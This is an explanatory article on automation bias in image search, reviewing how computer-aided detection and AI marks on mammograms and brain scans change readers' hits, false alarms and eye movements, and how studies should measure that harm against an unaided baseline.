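# Human over-reliance on machine suggestions when searching images

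## Searching images with a machine's help, and how to measure the harm of its errors

People searching images over-rely on a machine when they follow its wrong suggestion, or let it sway their decision, and so do worse than they would have done alone. This can happen in any search for a target, such as when radiologists look for tumours on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), security officers look for weapons in bags, or ecologists and their volunteers look for animals in pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the wild. Software now often shows its own answer beside the image or on top of it. Mammography has long used such software. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in the late 1990s, and the name covers both those older systems and today's AI tools, which mark suspicious places in much the same way.

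Evidence on how CAD affects people's decisions comes from experiments in which students and paid online volunteers search simplified images, studies in which experts read test sets, and real screening. The findings do not always agree, so it matters who was searching.

### One mammogram, with and without a mark

Suppose a woman without symptoms has a mammogram. The reader, the person who searches the image, must decide whether to recall her for further tests or send her home. On the screen, a red box surrounds a small pale patch near the edge of the breast. The box is a mark, a suggestion tied to a place in the image.

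If the boxed patch is a cancer, the model has marked it correctly, and a reader who would have missed it has another chance to find it. The reader may still dismiss the box as another false alert, and the resulting miss is the reader's error. If there is a cancer but no box, the model has made a false negative. A reader who searches as thoroughly as ever may still find the cancer, but one who is reassured by the lack of a box may stop early and miss it. If the breast is healthy and the box surrounds harmless tissue, the model has made a false positive, and the reader either rejects the mark or recalls a healthy woman. If the breast is healthy and there is no box, the model is correct, although the reader can still raise a false alarm unprompted.

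Two of these errors can occur together. When an image contains a cancer, the model may draw its box in the wrong place, both missing the cancer and marking an empty spot. A reader who trusts that box and recalls the woman has made the right decision for the wrong reason, but if an experiment records only "cancer" or "no cancer", the answer will count as correct.

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, included all of these cases in a laboratory task. Online volunteers searched 200 mammograms each. The researchers pasted one of four real tumours into 12 of the images and left the other 188 free of cancer, for a prevalence (the share of images that contain a target) of 6%. Red boxes appeared on 47 of the cancer-free images. A box marked the cancer correctly on 4, 8 or 10 of the 12 images that contained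 one, depending on the version of the system. Of the remaining images with a cancer, half had a misplaced box and half had no box. Another group searched without boxes, and its instructions did not mention CAD.

Anyone who quotes a model's accuracy or error rate has to say which images, or which marks, it covers. The researchers told some volunteers that the best version would highlight the cancer 83% of the time, which is true of the images with a cancer (10 of 12). But those volunteers saw 58 boxes, only 10 of which surrounded a cancer, so the positive predictive value of the marks (the share that were correct) was 17%.

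### Automation bias and its two errors

Concern that automated aids might introduce their own kinds of error developed in aviation research. In the 1990s, as flight computers took over navigation, fuel calculations and fault detection, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, even when that evidence correctly contradicts it. In *Automation*, her final report on the project to NASA, Skitka distinguished two errors that result from this bias. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. On a mammogram, an omission error is a cancer that the reader misses because no box surrounds it,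 and a commission error is a recall caused by a false box.

Both definitions contain the word "because", and one of Skitka's experiments shows how to test that causal claim. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle while watching a map and a set of gauges for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended the response. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Since the events were identical, general inattention cannot explain the difference. The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because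 they gained more on the announced events than they lost on the unannounced ones.

The aid also gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The other group received no directives, so Skitka had no comparable figure for it and used this result only as a description. Image studies can make a comparison because a reader without CAD may also recall a healthy woman. Researchers can count false alarms on the same images with and without the false mark and attribute only the increase to the mark.

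Complacency, a related term in the same literature, means poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that tried to explain both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention, found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. The first finding limits how far the flight experiments apply to radiology. A student who has to manage a joystick, a map and gauges has obvious reasons to leave one of them to the machine, and these reasons do not apply in the same way to a person with one image and one question. The case for automation bias in image search therefore has to rest on experiments with images.

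### Better discrimination, or only a different threshold

Researchers measure accuracy in a search task by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called the hit rate (H), is the share of target images that the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of target-free images that the reader calls negative, and the false-alarm rate (F) is 1 minus specificity. Overall percentage correct is a poor substitute when targets are rare. *Errors in visual search*, by Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, reports 3 to 4 actual cancers per 1,000 cases in screening mammography, so a reader who declared every woman healthy would be right more than 99% of the time.

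A mark can raise H and F together, and then it is not obvious whether the reader has improved. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. It assumes that every image gives the reader some amount of evidence for a target, that this amount varies from image to image along a bell curve, and that the curve for target images lies higher than the curve for the others. The reader says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. From H and F one can then calculate

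d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, in standard deviations. The quantity d′ is the distance between the two curves: how well the reader separates target from non-target. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. At zero the reader leans neither way, and a positive value means that the reader demands more evidence before saying "present".

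Suppose that a reader working alone has H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, which gives d′ ≈ 2.12 and c ≈ 0.22. With red boxes on the screen, the same reader reaches H = 0.90 and F = 0.20. Now d′ is still about 2.12, but c has fallen to about −0.22, so the boxes have changed many answers without improving discrimination. Among 10,000 women of whom 40 have cancer, this reader would find 36 cancers instead of 32 and would recall 1,992 healthy women instead of 996. Some screening programmes might accept that exchange, but the reader could have achieved the same result without software by recalling women more readily.

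These numbers are coarse when there are few targets. A volunteer who finds all 12 cancers has H = 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers usually replace the 1 with a slightly lower value (here 1 − 1/24, or about 0.96). A single c for a whole session can also hide the effect of marks, because a reader may become more willing to say "present" where there is a box and less willing where there is none, and the two shifts can cancel out. Calculating hit and false-alarm rates separately for marked and unmarked images avoids this.

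### Why searchers miss rare targets

People who search for rare things miss many of them, with or without software. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to this low-prevalence effect, using knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms as examples. In later experiments, making targets rarer, with no other change, has raised the share missed from 10% to 30–40%.

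Most of the effect comes from a shift in criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search with targets on about half of the images to one with targets on 1% to 30% of them. When targets were rare, people became far more reluctant to say "present" (a very large standardised difference of 1.80), while d′ showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because less precise studies reported larger effects, a common sign of selective publication, and more than half of the eligible effects lacked the data for inclusion. The shift was also stronger in experiments that gave feedback after every image, which few working searchers receive.

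Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence affects two settings. The response criterion governs whether the searcher judges each item they look at to be the target, and the quitting threshold governs when they give up and answer "absent". When targets are rare, the criterion becomes stricter and searchers quit earlier. A person can therefore miss a tumour after looking straight at it, or because they ended the search before looking at it.

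Wolfe and Van Wert also tested the opposite extreme, putting a target in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, and the rare "absent" answers became much slower, as one would expect of people who were reluctant to quit. The "present" answers did not speed up, though they should have if people missed rare targets merely because they fell into a rhythm of fast "absent" answers. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" followed the wave, but d′ and the time taken to answer "present" did not.

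The quitting threshold probably does not fully explain the low prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, pointed out that a person who watches a moving display continuously has no separate images to quit, so early quitting cannot directly explain misses there. They attribute the effect in such displays to an activation threshold, roughly how strongly an item must stand out before the searcher inspects it. A mammogram is a still image, though, so its reader does have to decide when to stop searching it.

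This matters for CAD because a mark, or its absence, changes the odds that an image contains a cancer. In the 83% version of the simulated mammograms, 11 of the 58 images with a box contained a cancer (19%), compared with one of the 142 images without a box (0.7%). Cancers were therefore more than eight times rarer in the unmarked images than in the whole set, where the rate was 6%. A reader who has noticed this, and who behaves as people generally do when targets are rare, will search the unmarked images less thoroughly and demand more evidence there. Even without blind faith in the machine, and with a correct estimate of the odds, that reader may still miss the one unmarked cancer.

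### Measuring the harm

People's agreement with a wrong suggestion is weak evidence of over-reliance, because they might have made the same error without it. A reader and a model may both miss a tumour because it is faint, and people and models find many of the same images hard. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who had not seen the model's answer were right on 66.3% of the camera-trap images that the model got right and on 50.5% of those that it got wrong. To show harm, researchers need the unaided baseline, meaning accuracy on the same images without the suggestion.

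Researchers can have the same readers search the same images twice, once with the aid and once without, usually some weeks apart so that memories of the images fade. This removes differences in skill between people from the comparison, but chance can still mislead anyone who looks at single cases. Li and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls in displays that each appeared twice, to test whether people miss the same targets again. If misses are random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates. If some targets are too hard for that person to find, the share should approach the smaller of the two rates. The misses were almost entirely random with clear letters, but a mixture of random and repeatable misses with letters of varying contrast on a noisy background, which is more like a mammogram.

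If a reader misses 20% of targets purely at random and searches the same images twice without any aid, they will find 16% of the targets only on the first pass (0.8 × 0.2) and another 16% only on the second. So a tumour that a radiologist found alone but missed with CAD does not show that CAD caused the miss. To show harm, a study has to find that radiologists miss more tumours in total with CAD than without it.

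In another design, readers give an answer, then see the machine's suggestion and answer again. This shows whether the same person changes their mind about the same image. But the readers have already finished a search without help, so the design cannot capture omission errors that come from quitting early. Readers may also defend an answer they have given more stubbornly than an unspoken impression. The method is therefore better suited to studying wrong marks than missing ones.

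Randomly assigning people to an aided or an unaided group avoids both difficulties, because nobody sees an image twice and nobody in the unaided group has learned to expect help. This design needs more participants, because people are no longer compared with themselves and the differences between them have to average out across the groups. Kunar and colleagues recruited about 100 online volunteers for each version of their system, but few studies could recruit that many radiologists.

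The most direct measure of harm is the loss against the baseline, which is unaided accuracy minus aided accuracy on the images where the suggestion was wrong. The overturn rate is the share of initially correct answers that people abandon after wrong advice, and measuring it requires the answer-first design. Because it leaves out answers that were wrong from the start, it shows how easily people give way, not how much accuracy they lose in total. The right–wrong gap is accuracy with right suggestions minus accuracy with wrong ones. It is simpler to measure because it needs no unaided condition, and it is the form in which a well-known experiment reported its results after showing radiologists suggested BI-RADS categories (the standard grades of suspicion for a mammogram).

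An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge.

| Images | Correct without the suggestion | Correct with the suggestion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's suggestion is right | 85% | 92% | +7 points |
| Model's suggestion is wrong | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Gap between the two rows | 25 points | 42 points | |

With the suggestion on the screen, these readers are right 92% of the time when the model is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Only 10 points of that 42-point gap are harm from wrong suggestions. Another 25 points were there before anyone saw a suggestion, because the images the model got wrong were also harder for people, and the remaining 7 are the benefit of correct suggestions. If every changed answer moved towards the model's, the overturn rate for these readers would be 10 out of 60, or 17%. If the model is wrong on one image in ten, its suggestions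 raise the readers' overall accuracy by 5.3 points, so they are better off with it, as the students in the flight simulation were.

Experimenters can remove the 25 points by deciding at random which images receive a wrong suggestion, so that images with right and wrong suggestions are equally difficult. To remove the 7 points, they also need an unaided condition. Planting errors also means that the researcher knows where every target is, whereas a radiologist in a clinic does not know at the time that she has missed a cancer. But planted errors may not resemble real ones. The pasted tumours in the simulated mammograms had to be recognisable to people without medical training once they looked at the right spot, so unaided volunteers had a fair chance of finding them, and a missing box could lower accuracy considerably. The cancers that a real model misses probably include many that a reader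 would have missed anyway, so planted misses may overstate the harm. Planted false marks may understate it, because a real model tends to mark tissue that looks suspicious, and a box around such tissue is harder to dismiss than a box around nothing in particular.

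## When the system fails to mark a target

A model that misses a target may mark nothing in the image or mark another spot. Laboratory volunteers, online participants and experienced breast-screening readers have all missed more of these unmarked targets when using a marking system than people do without one. The evidence on experts, however, comes from few readers and few cancers.

The usual explanation is that a mark stands out and draws the reader's eyes, so they spend time on the marked spot and give the unmarked areas less attention. After checking the mark, or seeing that there is none, the reader stops searching sooner than they would have without the system and never sees the target. A reader may also look straight at an unmarked tumour but dismiss it because they take the lack of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. Making people search for longer would not help in this second case,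 because the reader has already looked at the tumour.

### Looking at less of the image

Eye tracking can test the early steps in this chain. The eyes take in detail mostly during fixations, the short pauses between jumps, so mapping them shows roughly which parts of an image a person has examined. Eye tracking also helps sort misses by cause. In a search error, the eyes never land near the target. In a recognition error, they pass over it briefly, and in a decision error, they rest on it for some time but the person still answers "absent".

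Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers in a laboratory search for a letter T among Ls. Their simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, the letters that resembled a target. When it marked a distractor, observers were more likely to miss a target elsewhere in the display. Observers also looked at less of the display when it had marks, but they did not reliably answer faster. Some displays had several marks, and checking them may have used up the time observers saved by searching less of the display.

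### Stopping sooner

A later experiment, run almost entirely online, tested for early stopping by showing no more than one mark at a time. Its 163 participants looked for a rotated T among rotated Ls in displays of 12 letters, set in grey noise that imitated the texture of breast tissue. A third of the 300 displays contained a T. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle around one letter in every display that contained a T and in half of those that did not. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. Everyone searched the same letters, so the group without circles serves as an unaided baseline.

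| | No circles | Circle on 75% of targets | Circle on 25% of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Targets found when the circle was on the target | – | 89% | 84% |
| Targets found when the circle was on another letter | – | 42% | 62% |
| Time to answer "absent" correctly, with a circle on the display | – | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to answer "absent" correctly, with no circle on the display | 4.4 s | 3.5 s | 4.4 s |

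The more reliable circle clearly helped overall. But when it surrounded the wrong letter, people found only 42% of the targets, 21 points below the baseline. They also gave up sooner on displays that had a circle but no target, answering "absent" after 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for the group that saw the same letters without circles.

The same people took 3.5 seconds when a display had no circle, only a quarter of a second longer than when it had one. Most of their haste evidently came from settling on a shorter search for the whole session. A good aid can therefore make people less thorough in general, including on images where it marks nothing.

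The shorter search was partly reasonable. In the group with the more reliable circle, someone who found an L inside it had a 20% chance of finding a T elsewhere in the display, compared with 33% for someone searching without circles. With the less reliable circle the chance was 43%, and that group neither quit early nor missed more targets than the baseline. When asked at the end how often a target lay outside the circle, the two groups gave average estimates of 23% and 37%, so they had some idea of the difference. A paid volunteer who wants to finish may accept missing an extra 21 in every 100 targets outside the circle (about 5 in every 100 of all targets) to save about a second per display, but for a radiologist, finding a cancer matters far more than saving a second.

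The less reliable circle was just as conspicuous as the more reliable one but caused no measurable harm. This suggests that the harm did not come simply from the circle being conspicuous, although bright objects unrelated to the task can also cut a search short.

### No mark at all

In the letter experiment, a display without a circle never contained a target, so the experiment could not show what happens when the system fails to mark one. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested both missing and misplaced marks in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. Twenty-four volunteers, with an average age of 22, each searched 5,000 mammogram images, of which 100 (2%) contained a pasted-in cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of those 100 images and some other spot in 20, and the remaining 20 had no box. Boxes also appeared on 1,170 of the 4,900 images without a cancer. The same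 volunteers searched another 200 images, half of which contained a cancer. They were told that a box would most likely highlight the cancer if there was one, but could also be misplaced or missing.

Volunteers missed the fewest cancers when the box marked the cancer, more when it marked the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. At 2% prevalence, they missed about a quarter of the cancers in images without a box. False alarms were rare throughout, probably because they were all looking for one particular cancer they had seen beforehand.

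The proportions in the experiment suggest why having no box was worse than having a misplaced one. Of the 3,750 rare-cancer images without a box, 20 (0.5%) contained a cancer. Of the 1,190 with a box around ordinary tissue, 20 (1.7%) had a cancer elsewhere. Volunteers who checked a box and found nothing therefore had more reason to keep looking than those who saw no box, because a cancer was about three times as likely to be present. Volunteers also answered "absent" faster when there was no box. Kunar and colleagues note from earlier eye-tracking research that people who miss rare targets have mostly stopped searching before their eyes reach them, and the lack of a box seems to encourage that.

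These timings appear to contradict the letter experiment, in which people with the more reliable circle answered "absent" faster when a circle was present. The difference may be due to how hard the two tasks were. The cancer was easy to recognise once a volunteer looked at it, so searching a mammogram was quick and a box added something to inspect. The letters took several seconds to check, and a circle gave people a reason to skip some of them. The mammogram volunteers also saw thousands of images, so they had time to learn that an image without a box was almost always clear.

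Kunar and colleagues compared the volunteers who had CAD with 24 other people who had searched similar mammograms without boxes in an earlier experiment. Those with CAD missed significantly more of the cancers that had no box than the unaided group did (a standardised difference of 0.77, conventionally medium to large). But the CAD group had searched 5,000 mammograms and the unaided group 1,000 in its low-prevalence condition, so boredom could account for part of the difference.

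In later experiments in the same paper, people looked for a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign, which is closer to a radiologist's task. When the software failed, people again missed more masses, and this time they also raised more false alarms. With boxes in use, the rarity of masses no longer increased misses, so the harm does not depend on low prevalence. People were also more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the box. They had presumably seen the masses they misidentified, which suggests that the marks affected how they judged what they saw as well as where they looked.

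### Experienced readers when the software misses a cancer

Someone who has learned to recognise a cancer in a practice session may rely on the system's marks more than a professional would. In 2004 Zheng and colleagues reported that marks might reduce radiologists' detection of cancers in unmarked areas, but Kunar and colleagues point out that the study had only a few radiologists and a high prevalence of cancer.

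Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the effect in ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without software while a camera tracked their eyes, and six weeks later they read the same 60 with marks from Lunit, a commercial AI product. The software marked every region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's errors in the set. Of the 40 women with cancer, the software had detected the cancer in 26 and missed it in 14. Of the 20 without cancer, it had raised a false alarm in 14 and correctly cleared six. Pathology or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer.

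On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, a loss of 32 percentage points, or 45% of the unaided figure. A typical reader found ten of the 14 alone and five or six with the software. A news report on the full paper, Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, calls unaided sensitivity "32 percent higher", but 71% is 82% higher than 39%.

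All ten readers seem to have been affected. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, another report on the July 2026 paper in the journal Radiology, gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With ten people, the exact form of the test can give no lower p-value, and it gives this one only when all ten change in the same direction. The small number of cancers is therefore a greater weakness than the small number of readers, since a different 14 cancers might have produced a larger or smaller fall.

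These errors came from a real product, and unaided readers found most of the cancers it had missed. That partly answers the objection that a model mainly misses cancers people would have missed anyway, but these readers recalled women very readily when they worked alone. Among the 14 healthy women for whom the software raised a false alarm, unaided specificity was 21%, which means a typical reader recalled 11 of them.

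With the software, specificity on those 14 women rose to 39%. Oddly, false marks made readers less likely to recall healthy women, perhaps because of the scores beside the marks. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without the software, but only two did with it. A reader who was uneasy about a patch of tissue may have found a score of 35% reassuring.

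Readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. They recalled fewer women in both groups of cases, the missed cancers and the false alarms, and a general reluctance would explain both changes without any response to particular marks. The software could have caused this shift in criterion, but so could anything else that differed between the rounds, such as fatigue or a reader's sense of having recalled too many women the first time. The design cannot separate these causes because everyone read unaided first. Having half of the readers start with the software would have helped.

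The eye-tracking results give some reason to blame the software. In Hall's account, the researchers found that readers' gaze changed only where the software was wrong. Fatigue or familiarity should have changed how readers looked at the other images as well.

But the changes in gaze were small. On cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for a case with no marks, the difference is less than one fixation. Fixations were also slightly shorter in one group of cases, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These cases were the cancers that the software missed, according to AuntMinnie, but the false alarms, according to the researchers' abstract and Hall. The abstract and Hall are almost certainly right, since Hall quotes the researchers on a "more superficial review" of false marks.

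The researchers attribute the additional misses to reduced search effort. But one fixation fewer seems unlikely to make a reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14, unless that fixation would have landed on the tumour. The figures fit at least as well with decision errors, in which readers looked at the tumour, saw that the software had not marked it, and decided not to report it.

The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a reader would normally encounter, and this could bias the result in either direction. Readers who noticed so many errors may have learned to distrust the marks. If so, with a product that was usually right they would do worse on the cancers it missed, as the people with the more reliable circle did. They also had little experience with such software, and regular use might make them either more trusting or more critical. Paola Clauser, a radiologist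 whose accompanying editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced readers who are used to good performance might not notice if it changes after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of representative cases.

### A narrower search that finds more

A year earlier, a similar study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had found that radiologists performed better with AI. Twelve breast-screening radiologists from 10 institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI support. According to Hall (2025), the software was Transpara, which gave each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100.

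The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. With the software, it rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although either change could be due to chance. The radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast's area with the software and 11.1% without it, while the time they spent looking at the region of the cancer rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds.

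A narrower search is therefore not harmful in itself, since looking more at the marked areas is useful when the marks are on the cancers. The radiologists did not search for less time overall with the software (30.8 seconds, against 29.4 without it). Nor did they reach the cancer sooner than they did without it, when their eyes took an average of 3.4 seconds to get there. For these experts, the software seems to have mattered more for deciding how long to consider a suspicious spot than for finding it.

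A low risk score from the software can help or harm, depending on whether it is right. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes Radiology, describes a healthy 52-year-old woman whom seven of 12 radiologists recalled when they read her mammogram without the software. The software rated it as low risk. Gommers suggests in the release that low scores probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases. A low score would presumably reassure them even if the mammogram showed a cancer.

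Both studies can be right, because Gommers and colleagues averaged over all cancers, while Taib and colleagues reported separately on those that the software missed. Let m be the share of cancers that the software fails to mark, G the percentage points of sensitivity that readers gain on marked cancers, and L the points that they lose on unmarked ones. Then

change in overall sensitivity = (1 − m) × G − m × L

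In the study of NHS readers, the detection rate for cancers the software missed was 32 percentage points lower when readers used the software. It missed 35% of the cancers in that study's set, so readers would have had to gain 17 points on the marked cancers to break even. If it had missed only 10%, with the same 32-point loss, a gain of less than 4 points would have been enough.

The formula also shows how much harm an average gain can conceal. Suppose the software in the Dutch-led study had missed 10% of the cancers and the radiologists had lost 32 points on those. A gain of about 10 points on the other 90% would still have produced the observed rise of 5.5 points. Among 10,000 screened women, 40 of whom have cancer, readers would then find about 3.5 more of the marked cancers and miss about 1.3 more of the unmarked ones. They would find more cancers in total, but the software would help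 some women and harm others. According to RSNA, Gommers considers the risk from wrong output relatively low because AI can match radiologists in accuracy. That is a reason to expect few unmarked cancers, but it does not show that readers will catch them.

Marks do not always narrow a search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists who saw boxes while reading found the lesion sooner and looked at it for longer, but also spent longer on the image as a whole. How marks redirect attention evidently varies with the kind of image and the display.

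Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. AuntMinnie reports that they also warn against adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict for an existing model, because lowering its threshold for a mark catches more cancers only by marking more places. Another option is to show the marks after a first unaided search, which reduced total misses among the participants in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. A better model could reduce missed cancers without adding marks, but it would also make an unmarked image more likely to be healthy. If radiologists respond to those odds as the volunteers did, they will search unmarked images less carefully and be more likely to miss each cancer that the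 model still fails to mark.

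## When the system marks the wrong place or gives the wrong label

False marks should be easier to catch than missing ones, because the reader can look at the marked spot and see that nothing is wrong there. Very experienced radiologists often catch false marks, but junior radiologists have recommended more follow-up scans because of them. Students wearing headsets have also picked the wrong object because an arrow pointed to it. Radiologists at every level of experience have graded far fewer mammograms correctly when the system suggested a wrong grade than when it suggested the right one.

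### How a wrong suggestion gains acceptance

When an image has no target, a mark can make a reader spend several seconds on a spot they would otherwise have skipped, and harmless tissue may start to look odd when examined that closely. In a large scene, a pointer can lead someone straight to an object that resembles the target before they have seen anything to compare it with.

A mark can also lower the amount of evidence a reader needs before saying "present". In the 83% version of the simulated mammograms, 6% of all images contained a cancer, but 19% of the images with a box did. Suppose that a reader wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible and has a d′ of 2.12, as in the earlier example. Signal detection theory puts the best criterion at

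c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the probability that the image contains a cancer. This gives c ≈ 1.30 for an average image and c ≈ 0.68 for an image with a box. By lowering the criterion in this way, the reader finds 65% of the cancers in boxed images instead of 41%, but also raises a false alarm on 4.0% of the healthy images with a box instead of 0.9%. Even someone who responds perfectly to the odds will therefore accept some false marks on tissue that they would have dismissed alone.

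The calculation treats the box and the reader's own impression as separate pieces of evidence. But models tend to mark tissue that already looks suspicious, so a reader who is worried by a pale patch and becomes more worried on seeing a box around it may be counting the same evidence twice.

A suggested category can act as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. BI-RADS grades run from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), and a reader can often defend either of two neighbouring grades. A reader who would have chosen 3 without a suggestion may keep a suggested 4 because nothing clearly rules it out. A 3 usually leads to another scan some months later, while a 4 usually leads to a biopsy.

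In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing a model's output and gave reasons for any changes. They changed grades about equally often because the model had highlighted something they had overlooked, because they trusted it more than their first judgement, or for other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the model. People cannot always tell why they changed their minds, but the answers suggest that the same output can prompt one reader to look again and another to defer to the model.

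### False marks on healthy arteries

The clearest test comparing searches with false marks to unaided searches is a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists search 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. On ten of the scans, a commercial AI product had wrongly marked a harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel. The radiologists read every scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. They used the software for half of the scans in each session, so practice and fatigue should have affected both conditions about equally.

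The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm) and recommended any follow-up. Each level of experience had three radiologists, who together gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked arteries.

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", without → with the false mark | Recommended a follow-up MRI, without → with the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 |
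| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 |

False marks significantly raised suspicion across the whole group, but most of the effect came from the three inexperienced readers, residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology. Only their changes were statistically reliable. The very experienced readers recommended MRI for eight of the 30 healthy arteries without a mark, so the six MRIs they recommended with marks are not evidence of over-reliance.

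Most of the ratings that rose had started at "certainly no aneurysm", so the marks swayed readers who had been certain as well as those in doubt. The set-up may have encouraged this, because Kim and colleagues first showed the readers five correctly marked aneurysms to build their trust and told them to look at the marks before the scan.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few scans that drop could be due to chance.

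Two of the radiologists felt they would have to follow up a marked finding, even one they doubted, because of possible legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, so a radiologist who disagrees with the software has to justify the decision. Better training in recognising harmless vessels would not remove this pressure, and an experiment with no risk of being sued probably understates its effect.

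### A wrong category

When a system suggests a category, it may not mark a spot for the reader to inspect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS grades to 50 mammograms, using suggestions they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. All ten suggestions in the initial training set were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

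| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the right grade more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

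These figures are the gaps between accuracy with right suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones, though people often misquote them as the loss of accuracy that wrong suggestions cause. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, right suggestions never lowered accuracy and wrong ones never raised it, then the inexperienced radiologists' unaided accuracy could lie anywhere between 19.8% and 79.7%, and the loss could be anything from zero to 60 points. The loss was presumably well above zero, since even a junior radiologist should grade more than one mammogram in five correctly without help, but the experiment did not measure it.

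In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments, and from trials without the necessary comparison, as signals for further research. That is a fair description of this experiment's findings on the size of the harm. But the experiment does give strong evidence that the suggestions influenced radiologists, because a difference in difficulty alone would be unlikely to produce gaps this large.

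A larger online study gives a rough idea of the missing baseline. For *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so most were not specialist screeners. The radiologists graded both breasts in 15 cases, with eight of the 30 AI suggestions deliberately made wrong. They gave the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

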